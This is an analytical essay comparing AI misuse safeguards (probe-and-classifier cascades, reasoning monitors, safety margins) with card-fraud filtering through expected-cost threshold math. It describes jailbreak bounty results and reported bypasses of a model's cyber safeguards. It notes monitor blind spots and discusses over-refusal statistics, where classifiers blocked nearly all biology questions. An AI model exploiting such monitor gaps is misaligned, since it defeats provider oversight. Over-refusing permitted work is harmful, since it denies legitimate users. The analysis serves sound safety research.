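From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the new system in a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

If the probe uses no compute, the formula gives 0.055 × c2, compared with 0.43 × c2 for the earlier cascade. This is about eight times less, the same factor that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

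If the first stage needs no extra compute, the compute used for screening is proportional to the share of traffic escalated, and that share grows with the number of kinds of misuse covered. If a provider added similar probes for nine other kinds of misuse, and each of the ten escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the second stage would have to process 55% of all traffic.

The table compares the four systems.

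| System | Cost relative to the old design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

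The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no method worked on all eight questions.

At the rate of the previous cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one does not show that the probe made the system harder to break. The last two tests also used different questions and rewards from the first two. The evidence for checking the prompt and answer together is stronger. The three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the old design. The cascade and the probe then cut the computation needed for this approach by a factor of about 40, with no visible loss of protection.

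A bounty also gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. In the bounty test of the earlier cascade, no method drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert attackers outside the programme found methods that worked universally, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system may have similar gaps that 1,736 hours of testing did not reveal.

Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% of all traffic in the original 2025 system to 0.05% in the final one. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These figures come from different weeks and different models, so the small differences may mean little. Because they are shares of all traffic, they presumably include some correct refusals.

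### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-tier monitor that scans all conversations. In the first tier, fast classifiers detect whether the text is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If any of them flags the text, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that works out which category in a list of threats the answer belongs to and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

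A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a topic filter can have high recall, but it escalates a student's question about cell division along with a request for help with a pathogen. The share of traffic it escalates therefore depends on how common the topic is. If 15% of a service's traffic concerned biology or computer security, a perfect topic filter would escalate 15%, nearly three times the share that Anthropic's probe escalates. The approach suits a provider that wants to examine everything in a few dangerous fields. It would work poorly for detecting fraud or harassment, which can occur in a conversation about anything.

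The second tier is slow because, like other reasoning guards, it takes time to reason. The system card compares the safety reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a written policy to text. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard that the model can need a lot of time and computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. But a reasoning monitor works directly from the policy, so a provider can change the rules without collecting new examples.

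OpenAI also uses activation classifiers for the same purpose as Anthropic's probe, and first deployed them with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. For higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the stream before more text reaches the user. A separate check then examines the content, and the stream resumes or ends. Most pauses will presumably be false alarms, but a brief interruption inconveniences an honest user much less than a refusal.

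The system card reports a test of the model and its safeguards together by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore refused more of both kinds of request. These figures don't measure the monitor's recall, because SecureBio also counted cases in which the model itself declined to give a substantive answer.

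### Why a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes

Two checks are most useful together when they fail on different cases. To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues ranked recorded attacks by how suspicious each classifier found them. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less than those from the two separate classifiers. A weighted average of the probe and Haiku scores also stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a weighted average of the two separate classifiers' scores. They chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure success, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

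The likely explanation is that the two checks have different inputs. The separate classifier sees only the text and must interpret it with its own, smaller network. The probe uses the activations of the larger model, which must work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it. If a code is too obscure for the small classifier, its meaning may still be present in those activations. Anthropic also says that a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. That is plausible, but the published tests were attacks on the complete system and do not measure how well the probe alone resists manipulation.

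A probe can only form a weighted sum, while a full classifier can work through the context in many steps, which may be why the probe raised more false alarms about ordinary science. A probe is also tied to one model. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one.

How the checks are connected matters as much as how different they are. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10% of bad cases, independently of the other:

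- If a flag from either check is enough, together they miss only 1%.
- If both checks must flag a case, they miss 19%.

In a strict cascade, the second stage has to confirm the first, so recall falls when the two stages make different mistakes, but so do false alarms. OpenAI's first tier instead escalates text if any one of its classifiers flags it. Anthropic's weighted score is a compromise between these rules, since a high score from the probe can outweigh a slightly low one from the classifier.

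The model's own trained refusals are a further layer, and they too can fail on their own. OpenAI trains them for biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to have the same gaps. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the outside classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would not have noticed that the early version rarely refused on its own.

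### Misuse that never reaches the second stage

A first stage can have high overall recall and still miss every harmful request of one kind. Suppose that 95% of harmful requests are of a familiar kind and the other 5% are of an unfamiliar kind. If the first stage escalates 98% of the familiar requests and none of the others, its overall recall is 93%, but the second stage cannot catch any of the unfamiliar requests because it never receives them. Similarly, if a bank's rules flag only large or foreign purchases, small domestic payments made with a stolen card never reach its analysts, however skilled they are.

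Combining scores does not solve this, because Anthropic's system combines them only for exchanges that the probe has already escalated. The probe and the classifier may also miss the same kinds of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from another of their classifiers, which was trained on examples based on the same written rules. If that classifier labeled some kind of misuse as harmless, the probe learned to do so too.

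A provider can look for gaps by sending a random sample of unescalated traffic to the second stage. Sampling one exchange in a thousand would raise the cost of Anthropic's system only from about 0.055 to 0.056 of c2. But random samples seldom contain rare misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and missed by the first stage, the provider would have to process about 100 million exchanges to expect one in the sample, and the second stage would still have to recognise it. Reviews of whole accounts, hours or days later, may find some of the misuse that sampling misses.

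Deliberate attacks are a more efficient test, especially if the testers know which stage stopped them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting past the policies while leaving the model able to do the task. Such tests should also cover the software that connects the stages, because a better classifier doesn't help if that software fails to send it an exchange. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks.

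## How the threshold weighs losses against blocked customers

Every stage of a filter has a threshold, the score at which the system acts, and someone has to choose it. A lower threshold catches more fraud or misuse but also blocks more honest people. A bank can choose a threshold by estimating what each kind of mistake costs.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and F the cost of a false decline. Approving the payment costs p × L on average, because the bank loses money only if the payment is a fraud. Declining it costs (1 − p) × F on average, because a decline does harm only if the payment is legitimate. The bank should decline when approving would cost more:

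p × L > (1 − p) × F

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + L) > F, so the bank should decline when:

p > F / (F + L)

Suppose a missed fraud on a €100 purchase costs €100 and a false decline costs €5. The threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%, so the bank should decline a payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate. If a false decline costs €50, the threshold rises to 33%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. When a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false decline, the bank should accept up to 20 false declines to stop one fraud.

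The rule works only if p is a real probability. A score of 80 on Visa's scale from 1 to 99 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of fraud, so a bank has to check what share of past payments with that score were fraudulent. L and F must also be in the same units, which is easy when both are sums of money.

### A more precise model that cost more

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, compared a new model with the system that the Spanish bank BBVA was using at the time. Both models are now old, but the study gives the counts and costs needed to see how the threshold affects the result.

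BBVA's system used only the details of the current payment. The new model also used the card's history, which software turned into features by combining simple operations. For example, the software could extract the hour of each past purchase and average the hours to find when the customer usually shops. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then scored each payment using 236 features.

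The test covered 1.852 million payments, and the published counts imply that about 43,000 were fraudulent. Wedge and colleagues first chose the threshold that gave the highest precision with a recall of at least 89%. This method treats missing a €5 fraud as being as bad as missing a €5,000 one. They then tried multiplying each score by the payment's amount before choosing the threshold.

| System | Precision | False declines | Cost of false declines | Frauds missed | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
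|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BBVA's existing system | 12% | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, tuned for recall | 41% | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, scores weighted by amount | 22% | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

With the first method, the new model had more than three times the precision of BBVA's old system but cost the bank 50% more. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but the average fraud it missed was €122, compared with €26 for the old system.

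Weighting the scores by amount cut the total cost to €255,066, 43% less than the existing system's. Precision fell from 41% to 22%, because the model now flagged many large payments that were only slightly suspicious. The additional false declines cost about €144,000, but catching more fraud saved about €567,000.

If a false decline costs about the same for every purchase, weighting by amount follows from the expected-cost rule. L is then the amount and F is fixed, so for small p the bank should decline when p × amount exceeds F. Ranking payments by p × amount also suits a bank with a fixed intervention budget, like the 0.5% in Ant International's test, because it selects the payments with the largest expected losses.

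Wedge and colleagues also tested updating the historical features less often. Recalculating them every 35 days instead of every day raised the total cost from €255,066 to €322,251. This still saved €122,000 compared with BBVA's system, about 65% of the saving from daily updates. Most of the increase came from moving from daily to weekly updates, which raised the cost to €305,282. When the threshold was tuned only for recall, the totals ranged from €676,000 to €735,000 with no clear pattern, so a few large frauds may account for part of these differences.

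### Costs that the formula leaves out

The study counts the full amount of a missed fraud as a loss. For false declines, it assumes that half of the purchases go through on a second attempt, and that the bank loses its interchange fee on the other half. This fee is the issuer's share of the purchase price, which the study puts at 1.75%. On a €100 purchase, F is therefore 0.5 × €1.75, or about €0.88, and the threshold is:

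0.875 / (0.875 + 100) = 0.87%

Because L and F are both proportional to the purchase amount, this threshold is the same for purchases of every size. A bank that followed it would decline up to 114 legitimate €100 purchases to stop one €100 fraud. The calculation leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's embarrassment at the till.

Adding those costs changes the threshold a great deal. The second and third rows of this table use invented amounts.

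| Costs counted for a €100 purchase | F | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lost interchange only | €0.88 | 0.9% |
| Also €5 of profit that the shop loses | €5.88 | 5.5% |
| Also €20 for the customer's trouble and for later purchases made elsewhere | €25.88 | 20.6% |

An issuer that bears fraud losses but not the harm from blocking legitimate customers has a reason to decline payments that society would be better off approving.

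The wider costs are difficult to measure. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research, which put the value of wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and the cost of card fraud at $9 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a shop that loses a sale still has the goods. If half of the blocked sales went through on a second attempt and shops made a 10% profit on the rest, the lost profit would be $5.9 billion, which is less than the cost of the fraud.

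Lost future business may matter more. Javelin found that 32% of shoppers whose cards were declined stopped shopping at that merchant and another 26% shopped there less. Many of them presumably went to another shop, so competitors gained part of what the merchant lost. But even a modest loss of future profit per customer would be much larger than €0.88.

### Precision when fraud is rare

Every card in the BBVA test had suffered at least one fraud, and about 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent. In the bank's full data, which covers about three years, Wedge and colleagues counted 122,913 fraudulent uses of a card among 903.7 million transactions. That is a base rate of 0.0136%, about 170 times lower. (The study describes the share as under 0.002%, but its own counts give the higher figure.)

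Assume that the version tuned for recall would make mistakes at the same rates on all of the bank's cards. It caught about 88% of the frauds in the test and flagged 2.96% of the legitimate payments, so its precision would be:

(0.88 × 0.000136) / (0.88 × 0.000136 + 0.0296 × 0.999864) = 0.4%

With the same model, the share of correct flags would fall from two in five to one in 250. Out of roughly 300 million transactions a year, the model would wrongly flag almost 9 million.

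The assumption may be too pessimistic, because a card with no past fraud has only its owner's purchases in its history, and the model might therefore find the next legitimate purchase easier to recognise. Wedge and colleagues collected 4.7 million payments from such cards but left them out of the published test.

The scores themselves also depend on the base rate. The researchers trained the random forest so that the frauds, taken together, had as much weight as all the legitimate payments. If its scores were exact probabilities for a population in which half of all payments were fraudulent, they would need this correction before use on the bank's whole traffic:

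true odds = score odds × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The odds are the probability of fraud divided by the probability that the payment is legitimate. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.0136%. A payment would need a score of about 98.5% to reach the study's break-even probability of 0.87%. A threshold that works on a sample with a high share of fraud can therefore be far too low for ordinary payments.

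### Setting a guardrail's threshold

Guardrail designers often avoid estimating L and F by fixing the share of ordinary traffic they are willing to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. With the same settings, both systems refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic, and one refused about twice as much as the other. A refusal rate fixed this way is only approximate, because a system's actual users differ from those in the reference collection.

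A designer can also give the two kinds of mistake explicit weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, and gave the most weight to false alarms on traffic unrelated to cybersecurity.

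This does not mean that they considered a false alarm worse than a cyberattack. With base rate b, the average cost per request is:

b × L × share of harmful requests missed + (1 − b) × F × share of harmless requests flagged

The weights therefore reflect both how common each kind of request is and how bad each mistake is. Suppose that one request in a million is harmful and the designer gives the false positive rate ten times as much weight as the miss rate. The designer is then implicitly treating a missed attack as about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

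Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision. When the system sent about 8% of requests to Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. This design uses the extra computation on the requests where Flash is most likely to change the decision.

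Even a very low refusal rate can mean low precision. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's probe-based system, ten million exchanges would produce 5,000 flags. The rate of harmful exchanges is unknown, so the table gives results for three possible rates, calculated as if the filter caught every harmful exchange.

| Harmful exchanges | Number in ten million | Highest possible precision | Harmless exchanges blocked per harmful one |
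|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2% | 49 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.2% | 499 |

If one exchange in a million is harmful, at least 4,990 of the 5,000 flags are wrong. A bank would reject such a filter. Even under the BBVA formula, which counts little of the harm from false declines, a bank would accept at most 114 false declines per fraud of the same size. But 499 unnecessary refusals might do little harm compared with giving one person help with a biological weapon. Low precision alone therefore does not show that a guardrail is too strict.

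The table also gives averages, but the threshold should depend on the least suspicious exchanges that the filter blocks. If the average flagged exchange has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, exchanges just above the threshold have a lower chance. A provider could stop blocking these without losing much protection, if the scores are accurate enough to distinguish them from exchanges that are more likely to be harmful.

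### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm does less harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

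Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that it believes are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of blocked requests the "safety margin" and explains that it was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The expected-cost rule leads to the same policy when L is large. If L is 999 times F, the threshold is 0.1%, and 999 of every 1,000 requests exactly at the threshold are harmless. A provider that blocks these requests accepts many small harms to avoid a rare large one.

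The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which the simple rule leaves out. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look safer than it is. If the classifier's boundary is well within the range of scores for harmless requests, a jailbreak that shifts the score slightly will only unblock requests that were probably harmless.

In a separate post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes.

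| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data to an attacker's computer | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until the company can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
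| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow, although the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems to find weaknesses.

The classes depend on potential harm as well as the probability of bad intent. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because they can do so much harm. In the high-risk class, the same request may come from a hired tester or a criminal, and a classifier cannot reliably determine from the prompt who is asking or whether they have permission. In the low-risk class, L is smaller because the help is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

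More capable models should have lower thresholds, because L rises with capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives this reason for choosing a wider margin. But the company reports that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. For example, they block less defensive coding, though still more than the safeguards of the less capable Opus 5 do.

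Part of this improvement comes from distinguishing requests more finely. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own programs' source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons, but this distinction still separates attackers from defenders better than the topic of the request alone.

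### When the loss has no price

The amount of a card payment gives the bank a reasonable estimate of the loss, L, but a request to a language model includes no such figure. The loss from a request depends on whether the user intends harm, whether the answer would help, whether the attack would succeed and how much damage it would do. Estimates of the last three can differ by factors of thousands.

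Suppose that a false refusal costs $1 and that one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss per harmful answer, L, is then $1 million, and the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If the damage is $1 trillion instead, L is $100 million and the threshold falls to about one in 100 million.

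At that level, the rule can require the provider to block everything. If one request in a million is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, a request that it clears still has about a one-in-20-million chance of being harmful. This is five times the threshold, so even the cleared requests should be blocked. In general, when a filter with recall r wrongly flags few harmless requests, the rule recommends blocking everything if:

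L / F > 1 / (b × (1 − r))

A classifier that gives graded scores can rate a soup recipe request as much safer than the average cleared request. The problem remains in subjects where legitimate and dangerous work look alike.

Anthropic faced this problem in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Growing a pathogen may be a step towards a weapon, but scientists also do it to make live vaccines. The broad block let Anthropic offer the model for other subjects without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier.

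In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also have reduced this number, but it would have let through more harmful requests. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no recall figures, so it is unclear how much of the 85% reduction came from lower recall.

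Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional drug development. A refusal may cost a researcher in those fields far more than $1, as it may for a security team that needs to find a flaw before an attacker does. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, requires companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. So F can also be large and hard to estimate, and a provider that considers only the worst possible misuse will set its threshold too low.

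Blocked customers can also face a direct financial cost. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does so only for requests about biology, copying the model or developing frontier language models, the areas where it reports its lowest false positive rates.

### Counting only the added harm

One way to keep L within bounds is to count only the harm that the model adds to what people can already do. If free software can find a flaw, a model that refuses to find it protects almost nobody. Anthropic uses this test to sort searches for software flaws into its high-risk and low-risk classes.

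The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

A dispute soon after Fable 5's release was about this question. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

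Anthropic tested the method in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted the flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By this measure the added harm was close to zero, while the suspension took the model away from all its users. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders.

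The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The company accepted more false alarms to block behaviour that, according to its own evidence, added almost no harm.

The test of added harm has several weaknesses:

- The baseline changes whenever someone releases a new model or tool, so providers have to repeat the comparison.
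- Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but if one succeeds every time and the other once in fifty attempts, the first still helps an attacker more.
- If each provider treats its competitors' models as the baseline, one careless release gives all the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

The last problem has no close equivalent in card payments. A bank that approves a purchase on a stolen card loses money even if a less careful bank would have approved the fraudster's next purchase.

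### Severity classes and fixed budgets

A provider that can't put a price on each kind of harm may still be able to rank the harms. Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak increases an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily attackers can discover it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the others are. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an attack example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

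Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic designed the scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but similar levels could provide relative values of L for setting thresholds. Suppose L is 9 times F at the lowest harmful level and increases fivefold with each level above it. The thresholds for the four levels would then be 10%, 2.2%, 0.44% and 0.09%.

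This is more practical than estimating the loss from every possible attack, but the thresholds still depend on the two numbers chosen at the start. If each level multiplied L by ten instead of five, the top level's threshold would fall from 0.09% to 0.01%. "Several times" is too vague to show which multiplier is right. Anthropic's scale also lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's calculated severity level but never lower it.

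With a fixed refusal budget, the provider doesn't need these estimates, and a large L cannot shut down the service. The provider decides what share of traffic it is willing to block, then blocks the riskiest exchanges up to that share. If it can rank kinds of misuse by severity, it can use part of the budget on less probable but more dangerous requests, much as the BBVA researchers weighted scores by amount.

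But a provider can't tell from a budget whether the last refusal was worthwhile. Refusing 0.1% of traffic may be too strict when almost nobody is attacking and too lenient during a large attack. A threshold calibrated once on harmless conversations is more flexible than a strict limit on interventions, because refusals can rise when more harmful requests arrive.

An average over all traffic also hides how unevenly refusals fall. If 1% of exchanges concern biology, and the system refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, all of them about biology, then it refuses one biology exchange in twenty. Fable 5's early results were much more uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two testing companies. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, were passed to the weaker model. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly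 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to reduce the trigger rate to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious, while acknowledging why the company gives priority to avoiding missed harms. Either target would help users in general, but a provider could meet it while still refusing most of biologists' questions. Separate targets for biology, cybersecurity and everything else would make those refusals visible.

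## Between approval and refusal, with extra checks, reduced service and verified users

A bank that finds a payment slightly suspicious can ask the customer for more proof, such as a code or a fingerprint, and approve the payment once the customer provides it. An honest customer can usually pass this step-up check, so a mistaken challenge does much less harm than a mistaken decline, and the bank can challenge a payment on weaker suspicion than it would need to decline it.

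### How a third option moves the threshold

As before, p is the probability of fraud, L the loss from an approved fraud and F the cost of a false decline. Let a be the share of honest customers who fail the check or give up, and q the share of fraudsters who pass it. Ignoring the small inconvenience to customers who pass, the average cost of a challenge is:

p × q × L + (1 − p) × a × F

A challenge is cheaper than either approving or declining the payment when the odds of fraud, p / (1 − p), lie between these two values:

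a × F / ((1 − q) × L) and (1 − a) × F / (q × L)

In the earlier example, a missed fraud cost €100 and a false decline €5, so the bank declined any payment that was more than 4.8% likely to be fraudulent. The table shows how a step-up check changes this if 10% of honest customers fail it or give up.

| Fraudsters who pass the check | Approve without a check below | Decline outright above |
|---:|---:|---:|
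| 10% | 0.55% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.99% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

With the best of these checks, the bank challenges some payments it would otherwise have approved and many it would have declined. If 90% of fraudsters pass, the check is useless, because 90% of honest customers pass too. A step-up check can help only if fraudsters pass less often than honest customers, which means a + q must be less than 1.

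### Challenges in online card payments

Online shops and issuers run step-up checks through a protocol called 3-D Secure. Before requesting authorization, the shop's software sends the issuer details of the purchase and the buyer's device. If the issuer sees little risk, it confirms the buyer's identity without asking them anything. Otherwise the buyer has to respond, usually by approving the purchase in the bank's app or typing a code from a text message. The buyer can take a minute to do this because the time limit for authorization hasn't started yet. The shop then includes the result of the check in its authorization request.

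For most online payments, European Union law requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. This rule is known as strong customer authentication. The proof is also valid for only one amount and one payee, so a criminal who obtains the code for a €20 purchase cannot use it for a €2,000 one.

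Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five unchecked payments or they total €100. It may also skip the check for payees the customer has listed as trusted. For larger card payments, the exemption depends on the provider's fraud rate.

| Provider's fraud rate on remote card payments | Largest payment it may exempt |
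|---:|---:|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.01% or less | €500 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraud divided by the value of all the provider's remote card payments over 90 days. Each exempted payment must also pass a risk analysis in real time. A provider that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption at that level, so it has to challenge more customers.

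The formula shows why exemptions matter. Suppose a €100 purchase has a 0.05% chance of being fraudulent, and a challenge stops 90% of fraudsters but loses 10% of honest buyers. The challenge prevents €0.045 of fraud on average and costs €0.50 in lost purchases. It would break even only if fewer than about 1% of honest buyers gave up.

The share of buyers who give up is hard to measure. A challenge may fail because an honest buyer lost patience, a text message never arrived or a thief didn't have the phone. A simple failure rate counts all three, so it overstates the number of honest buyers who abandon a purchase.

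A similar exemption for language models would need a rate of misuse that an outsider could audit. The nearest published figures are estimates of how often a model's answers break the provider's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.05% of answers break the rules on harassment, before any outside safeguards act. But OpenAI's own software labelled those answers, and there is no equivalent of a cardholder who later disputes the charge.

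### Scams that pass every identity check

With bank transfers, the extra step can be a delay. A transfer in the United Kingdom must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed the payer's bank to hold it until the end of the fourth business day if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or a third party. The bank must normally tell the customer why it is holding the money. A euro instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has no time to phone the customer.

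A hold can help against fraud that an identity check can't detect. Suppose a caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move €8,000 to a "safe account". The customer logs in, passes a face scan and confirms the amount and the payee. Each check correctly shows that the account holder is making the payment, but the money goes to a criminal.

In the formula, q is close to 1 for this kind of scam. A challenge then costs p × L + (1 − p) × a × F, which is at least as much as approving the payment without one. Adding a second face scan or a hardware key wouldn't change the result, because the criminal doesn't need to impersonate anyone to the bank.

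Information about the payee is more useful. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. A mismatch may alert a customer who thinks the account belongs to their builder, but is less likely to alert one whom a scammer has told to expect a different name.

The bank can also ask what the payment is for. Scammers prepare their victims for this question, often by claiming that dishonest bank staff are part of the fraud, but a delay still gives the victim time to talk to someone else. The method works only if the customer is a victim who would stop the payment if they understood what was happening.

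### Answers with less detail, and answers from weaker models

Guardrails also have options between answering fully and refusing. The formula still applies if *a* is the share of an answer's value that an honest user loses and *q* is the share of the possible harm that remains.

A language model can limit the detail in its answer instead of refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to be as helpful as possible within the safety policy. A question about how ransomware spreads might receive a general explanation without working code. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse depending on the prompt, which worked badly when the user's intent was unclear. OpenAI reports that the new method improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, and made the model substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained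 to refuse.

The student and the criminal get the same explanation, so there is no need to guess who is asking. The method works well when most of the harm is in the details and most of the value is in the overview. For a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, nearly all the value is in the details, so a is close to 1 and a safe completion is little better than a refusal.

Another option is to send the request to a weaker model. Flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In the app, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose a weaker model.

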